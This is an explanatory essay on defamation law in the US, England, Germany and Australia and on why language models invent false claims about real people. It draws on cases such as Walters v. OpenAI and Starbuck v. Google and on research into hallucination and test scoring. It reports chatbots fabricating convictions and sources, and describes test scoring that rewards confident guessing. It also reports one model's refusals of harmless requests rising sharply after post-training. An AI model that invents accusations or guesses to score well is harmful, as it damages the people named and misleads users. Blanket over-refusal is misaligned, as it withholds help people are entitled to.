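# Defamation law across countries and what language models should say about real people

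## What is defamation, and how can a language model commit it?

Defamation is a statement that damages an identifiable person's reputation and is communicated to at least one person other than its subject. The written form is called libel and the spoken form is called slander. In most countries the injured person can sue for damages or for a court order against repeating the statement, and in many the state can also prosecute. Courts and legislatures developed these rules for newspapers, pamphlets and gossip, where a person always chose the words.

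A large language model is a program that learns statistical patterns from vast amounts of text and then produces new text in reply to a user, so no person chooses its words. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot run on these models, and people use them to look up job applicants, landlords, politicians and themselves. Chatbots occasionally produce false statements that a real person committed a crime, with a date, a place and sometimes a newspaper reference. Usually nobody at the company has seen the statement. Such a statement can be lawful in one country, grounds for a civil claim in another and a criminal offence in a third.

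### The elements of a claim

Most legal systems require four things for defamation: a statement of fact, a defamatory meaning, an identifiable subject, and publication. Some also require fault or harm. In the United States, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the elements are publication to a third party, a false statement of fact about the plaintiff, fault, and harm to reputation. In England, a claimant must be identifiable in the statement and must show that it reached a third party and caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part II* (2025).

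A statement of fact is one that could be true or false. "A is a dreadful accountant" is a judgement, but "A has a conviction for fraud" is a statement of fact, because anyone with access to the court records can check it. Browning (2026), a retired Texas appeals judge, argues in *Libel by Chatbot* that courts look at how words would strike a reasonable reader, whatever the defendant calls them, so a language model's output can state a fact even if the model only strings together probable words. Browning adds that companies which advertise their chatbots' bar exam scores are badly placed to say that nobody should take the answers seriously. Readers also know that newspapers make mistakes, and this has never excused a newspaper. The argument is convincing when a chatbot gives a bare, confident answer, but weaker when warnings surround the answer. A Georgia court gave weight to ChatGPT's warnings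 when it ruled for OpenAI against Mark Walters, a radio host whom the chatbot had falsely linked to embezzlement.

The meaning must also be defamatory, which means it would make other people think less of the person. A wrong date of birth is false but harmless. An invented criminal conviction is the clearest example of a damaging falsehood, but true statements can also damage someone's reputation if they leave something out. Browning's example of this "libel by omission" is an account of a prosecution that doesn't mention its dismissal.

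A statement usually identifies its subject by name, but other details can also do so. A newspaper printed a photograph of J. Michael Fitzhugh, a lawyer, with a story about the indictment of a different lawyer, Eugene Fitzhugh. In 1997 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a verdict for J. Michael Fitzhugh. In a chatbot's answer, a surname, a town and a profession may be enough to identify someone.

In defamation law, a statement is published when at least one person other than its subject receives it. A private chat with a single user can therefore count as publication. If a user types in their own name and the model lists invented crimes, the list has not yet been published. To bring a claim, the user needs evidence that someone else received the same allegations.

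Courts must also decide who published the statement. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* identifies the possible publishers as the system's owner, its developer (the company that trains the model) and its deployer (the company that builds it into a product). The lack of a human author does not necessarily prevent liability. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) relies on Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, who compares model output to older cases in which people carelessly designed or ran machines that produced words nobody intended. Browning cites a telephone directory that turned a transmission shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", into "Get it in rear". TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* reports that in May 2026 a Munich court held Google liable for the wording of an AI-generated summary above its search results.

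### Where legal systems differ most

If nobody can establish whether a damaging statement is true, an American claimant will generally lose, because the claimant has to prove, among other things, that the statement is false. In England the publisher will lose, because truth is a defence that the publisher has to prove. That burden is heavy for a newspaper, but it is a familiar one, and the reporter at least had notes. The developer of a language model would have to find evidence, after the event, for a sentence that nobody had researched.

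Legal systems also differ over fault, meaning the defendant's state of mind or carelessness. The English list above does not include it. American law requires a private person to prove negligence and a public figure to prove "actual malice", which means knowing that the statement was false or being reckless about whether it was. Actual malice does not require spite. According to Bizcommunity's *AI and defamation*, in South Africa the company would probably have to show that it had not been negligent.

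Any rule that requires fault is hard to apply to a language model, because a model has no state of mind for a court to examine. Some scholars therefore doubt that a claimant could ever prove fault. Browning would instead ask whether the people responsible for the system knew that a statement it was communicating was false or likely to be false. If that is the right test, a complaint changes the developer's position a great deal, because probably no one at the company knows the statement exists until the complaint arrives.

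The third point of difference is harm. The common law traditionally presumed that a libel did damage, so a claimant did not have to prove it. England and Wales now require serious harm, which may be hard to show in chatbot cases. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, points out that the false claim about Walters reached one person, who saw at once that it was wrong, and that an English claimant on similar facts might well struggle. *AI platform liability for defamation in Australia* (2026) calls the serious harm threshold an under-examined defence for platforms, since many false outputs are one-to-one communications of little impact. That is true of a single stray answer, but much less so of a falsehood that a model repeats to everyone who asks about the same person. The claimant will rarely know which has happened, because the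 company holds the records of other users' chats.

In some countries, defamation is a crime as well as a civil wrong. The German criminal code makes insult, defamation and intentional defamation separate offences. According to *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026), a paper on detecting these offences automatically, they differ mainly in whether the statement is an opinion or a factual claim and in whom it addresses. An insult can therefore be criminal without stating any fact, so not all of these offences require every common element of defamation. When a chatbot produces the statement, finding someone to prosecute has proved difficult.

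### Three ways an output goes wrong

In spring 2023 Volokh asked ChatGPT whether sexual harassment by professors had been a problem at American law schools, and requested at least five examples with quotations from newspapers. Of the five examples it gave, three appeared to be false and cited articles that did not exist. One of the three concerned Jonathan Turley, a law professor and media commentator. According to The Washington Post's *ChatGPT sometimes makes up facts* (2023), the output described Turley as working at Georgetown University and included a former student's complaint about sexual comments and attempted touching on a class trip to Alaska. It cited a Washington Post article of March 21, 2018. The article, the trip and the complaint were all made up, and Turley did not work at Georgetown.

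This is fabrication, a claim that no source supports. The invented citation made it worse, because a newspaper reference is what a careful reader looks for before believing an accusation. When the Post's reporters then asked Volokh's question again, the free version of ChatGPT declined to answer. Microsoft's Bing chatbot repeated the accusation and cited among its sources an opinion article in which Turley had described being falsely accused.

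Turley complained publicly, but he told 404 Media for its article *Not Just 'David Mayer'* that he had not sued OpenAI and that the company had never contacted him. By then, ChatGPT had begun to show an error message and end any conversation in which his name appeared.

Martin Bernklau, a journalist in Tübingen, Germany, had reported on criminal trials for decades. In 2024 he typed his name and town into Copilot to see how it handled his articles. The answer described a 54-year-old Martin Bernklau whom prosecutors had charged with abusing children and who had confessed in court. Further answers described him as someone who had escaped from a psychiatric hospital and swindled widows. According to heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester*, these details belonged to defendants in cases he had covered, and the chatbot also supplied his address, telephone number and,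 on request, directions to his home.

The error here is conflation, which means attributing one person's acts to another. The crimes and trials were real, and Bernklau's name was on the reports, so a crude check for the name and the crime in the same article would have found both. People who share a name face a similar risk. Browning describes a Bing summary that gave an accurate biography of Jeffery Battle, an aerospace lecturer, and then, after the word "However", reported the prison sentence of Jeffrey Leon Battle, who had been convicted over an attempt to join the Taliban. Both parts were accurate, but they described different men. The lecturer sued Microsoft in July 2023.

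Bernklau filed a criminal complaint, but the Tübingen prosecutors rejected it. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered*, they saw no crime because no real person was the author of the accusations. The claims disappeared after the Bavarian data protection office took the matter up with Microsoft, but they came back three days later. Bernklau later told a reporter quoted by Futurism that Copilot now seemed to block his name completely, though its behaviour kept changing. Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024) reports that by late September 2024, Copilot was giving a prepared answer explaining the error and clearing him. He had also hired a lawyer. Ibrahim (2026), in *AI chatbot falsely accuses journalist of crimes*, says only that he "initially failed" in seeking legal action, and no court judgment in the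 matter is known.

In 2005 Brian Hood, then chief financial officer of Note Printing Australia, a subsidiary of the country's central bank, discovered that the company was bribing foreign officials. He reported it, and a long series of criminal cases followed. By 2023 he was mayor of Hepburn Shire, near Melbourne, and members of the public began telling him that ChatGPT's output falsely described him as one of the guilty, with a conviction and 30 months in jail. Hood told The Courier (*Hepburn Shire mayor Brian Hood drops lawsuit against tech giant*) that he was disturbed by how much of the rest was right. Whole paragraphs had the correct names, dates and places, so a reader who checked a few of those details would have been more likely to believe the prison term.

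Hood never filed the lawsuit that headlines reported him dropping. In March 2023 his lawyers sent OpenAI a concerns notice, the first formal step towards a defamation claim in Australia. By his account the company ignored it, and after several reminders relied on a disclaimer on its website. OpenAI did change ChatGPT, so that the newer version correctly described him as the whistleblower and the older one returned an error when a user asked about his past. The change limited the damages he could expect, and he could not afford a trial. As Browning notes, he would also have had to show how many people had seen the false version. None of the three men obtained a ruling on whether the output had defamed him, so their cases are evidence of how models fail rather than of what the law is.

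### Two test answers

Real incidents are awkward to analyze under different legal systems because each incident has its own incidental details. With two invented incidents, it is easier to keep the facts the same from one system to the next.

A is an accountant in private practice, known only to clients and colleagues. A user who is thinking of hiring A asks a chatbot about A's background. The model answers that A has a conviction for fraud, but A has never been convicted of anything. Any of the three errors could explain the false answer. The model may have made up the conviction, confused A with someone of the same name, or mistaken A for the defendant in a fraud trial where A was an expert witness.

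Suppose a user asks a language model about the record of M, a minister in a national government, and the model answers that M took a bribe. People have publicly accused M of this, but no court or inquiry has found it proved, and nobody outside the affair knows whether it is true. An accurate answer could mention that M has been accused of taking a bribe, but the model's answer presents the allegation as fact.

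The two answers raise different legal problems. A is easy to prove false, but the question of fault and the very small audience make a claim difficult. M is about a powerful public figure and may reach a large audience, and the result can depend entirely on who has to prove what.

In both cases the model *stated* the claim, but a model has four other options. It can *hedge* by marking within the answer how sure it is of this particular claim; a general notice on the page that answers may be wrong is a disclaimer, not a hedge. It can *attribute* the claim to a source, for instance by naming the newspaper that reported the allegation against M and adding that nobody has proved it, provided that the newspaper exists and did report it. It can *abstain* by leaving out the alleged conviction while still telling the user about A's qualifications and how to check the professional register. Or it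 can *refuse* the whole request. Refusal is common in at least one recent family of open models. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that in tests with questions about private people, the vast majority of outputs were refusals, and most of the rest carried disclaimers or could not reasonably be tied to a real person. The error messages for Turley and Hood were blunt refusals, and they also kept users from learning that Hood was the man who had reported the bribes.

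## How often do models say false things about people, and why?

Language models are much more reliable about famous people than about obscure ones. The career of a head of government appears in thousands of training documents, while A, the accountant, may appear once in a professional register or not at all. The usual tests of models have also rewarded a guess over "I don't know", so a model asked about A can give a specific, confident but baseless answer.

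### Facts that appear only once

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text, which produces a base model. In post-training, developers adjust the base model to answer questions helpfully and, ideally, truthfully. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that pretraining would lead to false statements even if every sentence in the training text were true.

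"Why Language Models Hallucinate" opens with the example of its lead author Adam Kalai's birthday. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, for the date and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A model can't work out Kalai's birthday from other people's birthdays. Models rarely misspell words, by contrast, because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the text they learn from.

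The proof compares writing with sorting true statements from false ones. Half of the statements to be sorted are true ones from the training text, and half are random falsehoods. The model accepts every statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. If it can't tell Kalai's birthday from the other 364 dates, it will sort badly. Kalai and colleagues show that a base model's error rate when writing is at least about twice its error rate when sorting, so it will produce the kinds of falsehood that it can't identify when sorting.

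An idea of Alan Turing's helps to estimate how common such facts are. Suppose someone reads a stack of news stories, each about one person, and a fifth of the stories concern someone who appears in no other. The chance that the next story concerns a new person is then roughly a fifth too. In the same way, the share of facts that a model has seen exactly once indicates how much it has never seen. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

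error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here, s is the share of training examples whose question appears, with an answer, exactly once. E is the number of possible wrong answers, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the real frequencies. Base models tend to have a small δ. If s is 20%, E is 364 and N is a billion, the two middle terms together subtract about one percentage point, so the model's error rate will be at least 19% minus δ.

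*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had already proved a simpler version, without questions or the option of abstaining. *Innovation* (2026) notes that one form of that earlier bound gives no information once the training text is large enough relative to the number of statements missing from it, and derives other lower bounds to complement it. The general pattern, that a model will get more wrong the more facts it has seen only once, is well supported. The exact percentage is not a forecast for any chatbot, because the theorem describes an idealised set of facts and a model before post-training.

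The question "Does A have a conviction for fraud?" has only one wrong answer, compared with 364 for a birthday. With E equal to 1, the formula subtracts 2 and no longer implies that a model must make any errors. A model can do well on that question by always answering no, since few accountants have convictions. A false accusation is more likely when someone asks what A was convicted of, because the question presupposes a conviction and has many possible wrong answers. Volokh's request for at least five examples of harassment created the same risk, since a model with only two real examples would have had to give him fewer than he asked for or make up three more.

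Models also make mistakes about facts that are not rare. Invented references are among their best-known failures, even though published articles are usually mentioned in many bibliographies, web pages and other articles. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, suggest that the cause may be that a neural network stores such things less reliably than a database of titles does. Unreliable storage may also be why ChatGPT gave the right names and dates in its output about Brian Hood but described him, the whistleblower, as one of the guilty. In the case of M, the minister, the model will have seen the bribery allegation many times, perhaps often in articles that treat it as proved. Models can repeat errors from their training text, and are more likely to do so when those errors appear there often.

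### Why a guess has paid

Post-training could remove many of these errors, because a model can learn to admit that it has no answer. For this reason, *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the 2025 paper, says that hallucinations are not inevitable. They have persisted partly because of how researchers score models on tests.

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 1% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.01 points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing is always the better strategy. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth gave some, but could still score an answer that admitted uncertainty below one that contained a falsehood. Developers use these scores to choose training methods and compare models, so models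 continue to guess.

The remedy they propose is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. The test sets a confidence threshold, t. A correct answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer scores minus t/(1 − t). If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t at 0.5, a wrong answer costs 1 point. With t at 0.75 it costs 3, and at 0.9 it costs 9. A model that is 80% sure therefore expects 0.6 points from answering at the lowest of these thresholds and loses a full point, on average, at the highest. It should answer in the one case and abstain in the other.

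The rule depends on the model having a reasonable estimate of p. It also treats all mistakes within a test alike, so a wrong birthday is penalized as heavily as an invented conviction unless someone sets a higher threshold for accusations. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a threshold when they ask a chatbot something, so a developer still has to decide how sure the model should be before it answers them.

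### Familiar names and missing facts

Some researchers have searched inside models for features that determine whether they answer or abstain. Features are patterns of internal activity that correspond to something recognisable, such as a topic or a name. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) identified features in Google's Gemma models that were active almost exclusively for entities familiar to the model, and others almost exclusively for unfamiliar ones. When the researchers artificially strengthened a "known entity" feature during a question about a made-up athlete, the model became more likely to invent an answer.

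Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. The model declined to answer by default, because a set of features pushed it towards saying that it had too little information. A famous person's name activated "known answer" features, which suppressed this default. The model therefore answered a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declined one about "Michael Batkin", an unfamiliar name. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features during the Batkin question, the model replied, quite consistently, that Batkin played chess.

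The mechanism can also fail without any interference. A name may be familiar enough to suppress the default even though the model has learned almost nothing else about the person, and the model then produces something plausible. When a user asked the same model for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper in his field that he had not written. People who are slightly known may therefore be at greater risk than complete strangers. Martin Bernklau's name had appeared for decades above reports of criminal trials, so a model could easily have learned to connect his name with crime without learning that he was the reporter. This explanation of Copilot's error is conjecture, and Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the computation even in short, simple exchanges.

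Research on other models suggests that the signal to abstain from answering is often present but too weak. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten open models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They gave each model questions it could not properly answer, for instance because the accompanying passage did not contain the answer. Just before the model produced its first word, they compared how strongly it favoured its likeliest opening for a real answer and its likeliest opening for a reply like "I don't know". On average, the models leaned towards answering 27% of these questions, with a range from 11% to 41%.

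A model processes a question in successive layers. Nguyen and colleagues found that the components favouring an answer acted in earlier layers, while those favouring abstention acted later and often failed to reverse the decision. Amplifying the answering components tenfold almost eliminated unnecessary abstentions, but amplifying the abstaining components even a thousandfold did little to stop unfounded answers, so simply strengthening a model's tendency to abstain may not work. A small separate program that used the activity of all these components to decide when to answer was right 12.2 percentage points more often than the models' own leanings towards answering or abstaining. The questions were not specifically about people, but the result suggests that a model's internal activity often contains usable evidence that it lacks an answer, even when it gives one.

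### What current tests measure

The errors remain common on hard factual questions. SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short questions with definite answers, such as which years the Mexican politician Santa Anna was vice president. Kalai and colleagues gave it to four leading models of late 2025, all of which now have successors. They also tried a simple check in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. The percentages below are calculated from their published scores.

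| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Correct with check | Wrong with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 were right equally often, and a ranking by accuracy would put both above Claude Opus 4.5, which made far fewer errors because it declined a third of the questions. The check cut GPT-5's errors by about two-thirds but also lowered its accuracy by seven points, so a developer who cared about the ranking would leave the check out. The models were also overconfident. When the question stated that a wrong answer would lose the equivalent of 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, which is worse than if they had never answered.

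The check works because a model that is making something up tends to give a different answer each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Kalai's birthday. It is much less useful against a falsehood that the model repeats consistently, and it left about two-thirds of Claude Opus 4.5's errors in place. A consistent falsehood is also worse for the person accused, because everyone who asks about them may receive it.

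SimpleQA covers many subjects, while some other tests concentrate on people. OpenAI's PersonQA, which has appeared in the system cards the company publishes with new models, asks about people whose details are publicly available. A test like this needs an answer key, so it favours people with well-documented lives and provides little information about A.

Switzerland's open Apertus models show that a model can get better at declining questions about invented things without becoming more accurate about real ones. In *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) tested versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on HalluLens, which asks about both. The smaller version abstained on 87% of questions about invented entities, up from 27% for its predecessor. On short factual questions about real entities, it gave false answers 71.5% of the time, almost the same rate as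 its predecessor. The larger version did so 59.6% of the time, slightly more often than its predecessor.

A misfiring "known entity" mechanism would produce this pattern, although the test did not examine the models' internals. The pattern is also worse for defamation than the reverse would be, since an invented person has no reputation to lose. General caution did not solve the problem. The smaller version's refusal rate on a test of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests rose from 3.6% to 81.5% during post-training. Some of those requests did deserve a refusal, but a model can evidently become very reluctant to help and still give false answers about real subjects.

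### Testing for false accusations

The Apertus team also tested for defamation of private people before releasing the models. Evaluators posed as users looking for information about a real person. They used two-step prompts to see whether the model would treat an invented lawsuit as real. They also looked for answers that had enough correct detail to identify a private person but got the person's biography wrong. They tested in English, German, French and Italian, and in Serbian, which they included because it has relatively little training text and a different alphabet.

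The model almost always rejected the false premise that there was a lawsuit, except in Serbian. Results also varied widely between names. Xu and colleagues give no counts, so we can't calculate an error rate or tell how much worse the model did in Serbian. Similarly, when evaluators asked health questions that assumed something harmful was true, the models consistently warned them, except in the low-resource language. The team judged the models better than other widely used open models and released them.

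A Serbian speaker who asks about A's lawsuit may therefore receive a false confirmation where an English speaker would receive a correction. An English-language test with English names would have missed this problem, and even five languages are very few for models that people use worldwide. The name may matter as much as the language. If a person's name has several spellings in the Latin alphabet, the text about them may be split among those spellings, with little under each. Text about someone with a very common name is mixed with text about many others who share it. A useful test would therefore ask the same question with different names.

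Most tests also use single neutral questions without follow-up. Real users ask leading questions, repeat rumours and press for details, sometimes over dozens of messages, and an early error can become an assumption later in the conversation. The Apertus developers learned from users that the previous version's text broke down in long conversations, especially when people switched languages, which their benchmarks had not measured. The problem was mostly repetitive text rather than false accusations, but single-question tests would miss both.

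### How a low rate becomes many accusations

Most of these tests count a wrong date and an invented crime equally, though invented crimes are presumably much rarer. Suppose a chatbot answers a million questions a day about real people, and one answer in 10,000 falsely attributes a crime to someone. Although 99.99% of its answers would be free of this error, it would still make 100 false accusations a day, or 36,500 a year.

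An ordinary test could easily fail to detect such a rate. If a model makes no false accusations in n independent questions, its highest plausible rate is about 3/n, by a common rule of thumb for 95% confidence. A model that made none on a test as large as SimpleQA could still make one in about every 1,400 answers. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, a developer would need about 30,000 questions with no false accusations, and the questions would have to resemble what users ask.

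Even a very accurate model can be wrong about most of the people it accuses, because few people have done what it accuses them of. Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 accountants have a conviction for fraud, and that a model correctly reports 90 of those convictions but also wrongly reports a conviction for one in every 1,000 of the other accountants. It makes about 100 false reports and 90 true ones. It is right about 99.9% of the accountants, yet more than half of those it describes as convicted fraudsters have no conviction. A user who reads that a particular accountant was convicted can't tell from the answer whether it is true.

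## When can a developer be liable in the United States?

A developer is liable in the United States only if a claimant proves, among other things, that somebody was at fault for a chatbot's false statement. As of early December 2026, no claimant is publicly known to have proved this or won damages from a developer in an American court. The one court known to have decided such a case on its evidence ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. Two courts allowed cases against Google to continue in 2026, but neither decided whether Google had done anything wrong.

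### What a claimant must prove

In 1960 The New York Times printed an advertisement by supporters of Martin Luther King Jr. that got several details wrong about how the police in Montgomery, Alabama, had treated student protesters. L. B. Sullivan, the city commissioner in charge of the police, sued for libel, and a jury awarded him $500,000. The US Supreme Court threw out the award in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). The justices reasoned that anyone who criticises officials will sometimes make mistakes, and people who have to pay for every mistake will also hold back true criticism. An official therefore has to prove actual malice, and the Court soon applied the same rule to other public figures.

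Under *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), a reporter is reckless about the truth only if they had serious doubts about a story and published it anyway. Merely forgetting to check it is not enough. The plaintiff must also prove actual malice with "clear and convincing" evidence, whereas most civil claims need only be shown to be more likely true than not.

*Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) dealt with people who have not sought public attention. A magazine had falsely implied that Elmer Gertz, a Chicago lawyer, had a criminal record, and had called him a Leninist. The Court held that states could let a private person win without proving actual malice, as long as they required some fault. Most states chose negligence. Someone who proves only negligence can recover for actual harm, including humiliation and distress, but a court may not presume harm or add punitive damages.

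Two later cases refined these rules. In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), a credit agency had falsely told five subscribers that a construction company was bankrupt. The Court treated the report as a private matter and let the company recover presumed and punitive damages without proving actual malice. *Philadelphia Newspapers v. Hepps* (1986) required private claimants to prove that a newspaper's statement was false if it involved a matter of public concern. The Court left open whether that rule also protects defendants outside the news media, and it is unclear whether a chatbot company would count as news media.

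| Claimant and subject | Fault | Who proves truth or falsity | Damages without proof of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public official or public figure | Actual malice | Claimant | Only with actual malice, if state law allows |
| Private person, matter of public concern | At least negligence | Claimant, at least against news media | Only with actual malice, if state law allows |
| Private person, private matter | Usually negligence | Depends on the state | If state law allows |

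Some politicians and judges want to abolish the actual malice rule. *Supreme Court Decides Not To Destroy The First Amendment Just Yet* (Masnick, 2026) reports that the Court refused to hear an appeal by the lawyer Alan Dershowitz, who had hoped to overturn *Sullivan* through his case against CNN. Justice Clarence Thomas used the occasion to criticise the rule again, but it remains the law.

### Whose state of mind counts?

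*Sullivan* also offers some guidance on text that no human wrote. The Times had articles in its files that contradicted the advertisement. The justices held that this did not prove the newspaper knew of the errors, because the knowledge had to be "brought home" to the people responsible for publishing the advertisement. A model's training text resembles those files, though it is far larger. It may include an accurate biography of the person the model accuses, but that doesn't prove anyone at the developer knew the accusation was false.

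Like Browning, Volokh considers the company's state of mind rather than the AI's (The Volokh Conspiracy, his legal blog, 2025). This is difficult in practice because people in a company know different things, and the claimant has to find those with the relevant knowledge.

The most obvious people to examine for actual malice are those who built and released the model, because they knew that it would produce some false statements. But a newspaper editor also knows that tomorrow's edition will probably contain a mistake, and courts have never treated that as knowing that a particular story is false. Two lawyers writing for Bloomberg Government suggest that courts may ask whether the company was reckless in designing, training or deploying a model that was likely to produce falsehoods. Actual malice would be hard to show this way unless the developer had seen more specific evidence, such as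 internal tests in which the model repeatedly invented convictions for people with clean records.

The same evidence is much more useful for proving negligence, which concerns the precautions a reasonable developer would take. A claimant could ask why the developer did not have the model answer twice and abstain when the answers conflicted. The developer could reply that this check also removes correct answers. A jury can weigh that trade-off only if someone presents evidence of it.

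The Bloomberg Government article predicts that courts will probably view a failure to act after a complaint as evidence of reckless disregard. The claimant's task still isn't simple, because the person who opened the letter may have no control over the model, and the model may repeat the accusation with a different date or victim. A court would then have to decide whether a complaint about one version counts as knowledge of the next. Preventing new versions is also harder than leaving a sentence out of a newspaper's next edition, because the developer has to block text the model hasn't generated yet.

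### Does Section 230 protect a model's own words?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) could make these questions about fault irrelevant. It bars courts from treating the provider of an online service as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". If a Facebook user posts a libel, the injured person can sue the user but not Facebook. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court applied this protection even though the company had learned of the false posts. A developer with the same protection could ignore complaints without becoming liable for defamation.

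The dispute is over the word "another". The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. Volokh argues that a chatbot's output is the company's own information, because its program composed the words. He and a fellow guest defended that view in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a discussion recorded six days after the *Starbuck* ruling. The program learned from other people's writing, but journalists do too, and their articles are still considered their own work. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have also said that it does not cover generative AI, although judges interpret a statute's text rather than its authors' later opinions.

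The best reply relies on a case about a search engine. Colin O'Kroley searched for his own name on Google and found a result that showed the words "indecency with a child" just before it. The words came from a different case, listed next to his in a collection of court decisions, and Google's software had joined the two fragments with an ellipsis. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected Google, because somebody else had supplied the text and Google had only shortened and displayed it automatically. A developer could argue that an AI summary is a longer version of the same thing, because websites supply the facts, the user supplies the question, and the software treats every subject alike.

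That reply is convincing when a model quotes or closely paraphrases a false accusation from a website. It fails when the model invents the accusation, because nobody else provided it. Courts often ask whether a service "materially contributed" to what makes the content unlawful, and a model that invents a conviction has contributed all of it. Cases between these two are harder. If a newspaper reports that M has been accused of bribery and a model turns this into "M took a bribe", the newspaper supplied the subject but the model supplied the defamatory part. Reason's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) describes claims about mischaracterisation rather than outright invention, which could force a court to decide where the line is.

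No appellate court is known to have done so. The *Walters* judgment rested on other grounds, and Google did not rely on Section 230 when it asked a Delaware court to dismiss *Starbuck*. Section 230 would be a complete defence, so these companies' restraint suggests some doubt that it would succeed, though they may also prefer to win on narrower grounds first.

### Walters v. OpenAI

In May 2023 Fred Riehl, a journalist who covered gun issues, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. When he supplied a link to the complaint, ChatGPT responded with a warning that it could not access the internet. It later produced a summary anyway, which stated that the lawsuit accused Mark Walters of embezzling the foundation's money. The lawsuit did not involve Walters or embezzlement. Riehl never published the claim.

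Walters sued in Georgia the following month. Judge Tracie Cason refused to dismiss the case in January 2024 (Brown and Hummel, 2024, *Judge Denies Motion to Dismiss AI Defamation Suit*). At that stage a judge assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they could support a claim, so the ruling did not indicate that Walters would win. Sixteen months later, the court gave summary judgment to OpenAI because it found that the evidence left nothing for a jury to decide.

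Judge Cason gave three reasons, each enough to defeat the claim. The first was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as stating actual facts. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) lists the chatbot's warning about the internet among the court's reasons. Riehl had also received false answers from ChatGPT before and had agreed to terms warning of them. He testified that he did not believe the accusation at first, and Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* notes that he confirmed it was false within 90 minutes.

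This part of the judgment depends heavily on who asked the chatbot. If a landlord with no experience of chatbots had received the same sentence about a prospective tenant, most of these facts would have been absent. AEI, a Washington think tank, published an analysis praising the outcome for giving developers a reason to be open about their products' faults. That is a benefit, but a warning costs much less than a more accurate model, and a rule that rewards warnings gives developers little reason to pay for accuracy.

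The second reason was that Walters had not proved fault. The court treated him as a public figure on gun rights, so he needed to prove actual malice, but it held that he had not even proved negligence. According to Haynes Boone, he offered no testimony, documents or expert report showing that OpenAI had been careless. He argued instead that a prudent person would not release a system that makes up statements about people. Judge Cason answered that this would put OpenAI at fault simply for operating ChatGPT, whatever precautions it took, which amounts to liability without fault. OpenAI had evidence of its efforts to reduce false outputs, and an expert whom Walters did not rebut.

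Her answer is sound but limited. *Gertz* does forbid liability without fault, and every current model makes some mistakes. But Walters's evidence had a gap that another claimant could fill by naming a specific precaution that competitors used and OpenAI did not.

Finally, Walters could not recover damages. He conceded that the output had not harmed him, and the court would not presume that it had. Georgia law also barred punitive damages because he had not asked OpenAI for a correction before suing. A claimant who asks for a correction first and can name a lost client would avoid both problems. A state trial court made the decision, so judges elsewhere can disagree with it.

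### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, an American filmmaker and conservative activist, sued Meta in April 2025 over false statements by its chatbot, including that he had taken part in the riot at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. Meta settled that August and made him an adviser on political bias in AI, so no court ruled on the claim. In October he sued Google in Delaware.

Starbuck says he had been complaining to Google for almost two years. In December 2023 he found that Google's chatbot, Bard, falsely linked him to a white supremacist. He posted about it on X, tagging the chief executive, and a Google employee wrote to him the same day. In February 2024 she told him that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. He sent letters to Google's legal department on July 31 and August 12, 2025. The lawsuit concerns 22 outputs from between August 14 and October 17 of that year.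 They include accusations of rape and stalking, and claims that he was convicted of assault and pleaded guilty after shooting a man in the leg. Starbuck alleges that all of these claims and the sources cited for them were invented, and Google has not argued that any of the claims are true.

In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) denied Google's motion to dismiss on July 24. At this stage, Delaware applies a standard that is very easy to meet. The judge had to accept Starbuck's factual allegations and ask whether it was reasonably conceivable that he could win, a test she described as one of possibility rather than probability.

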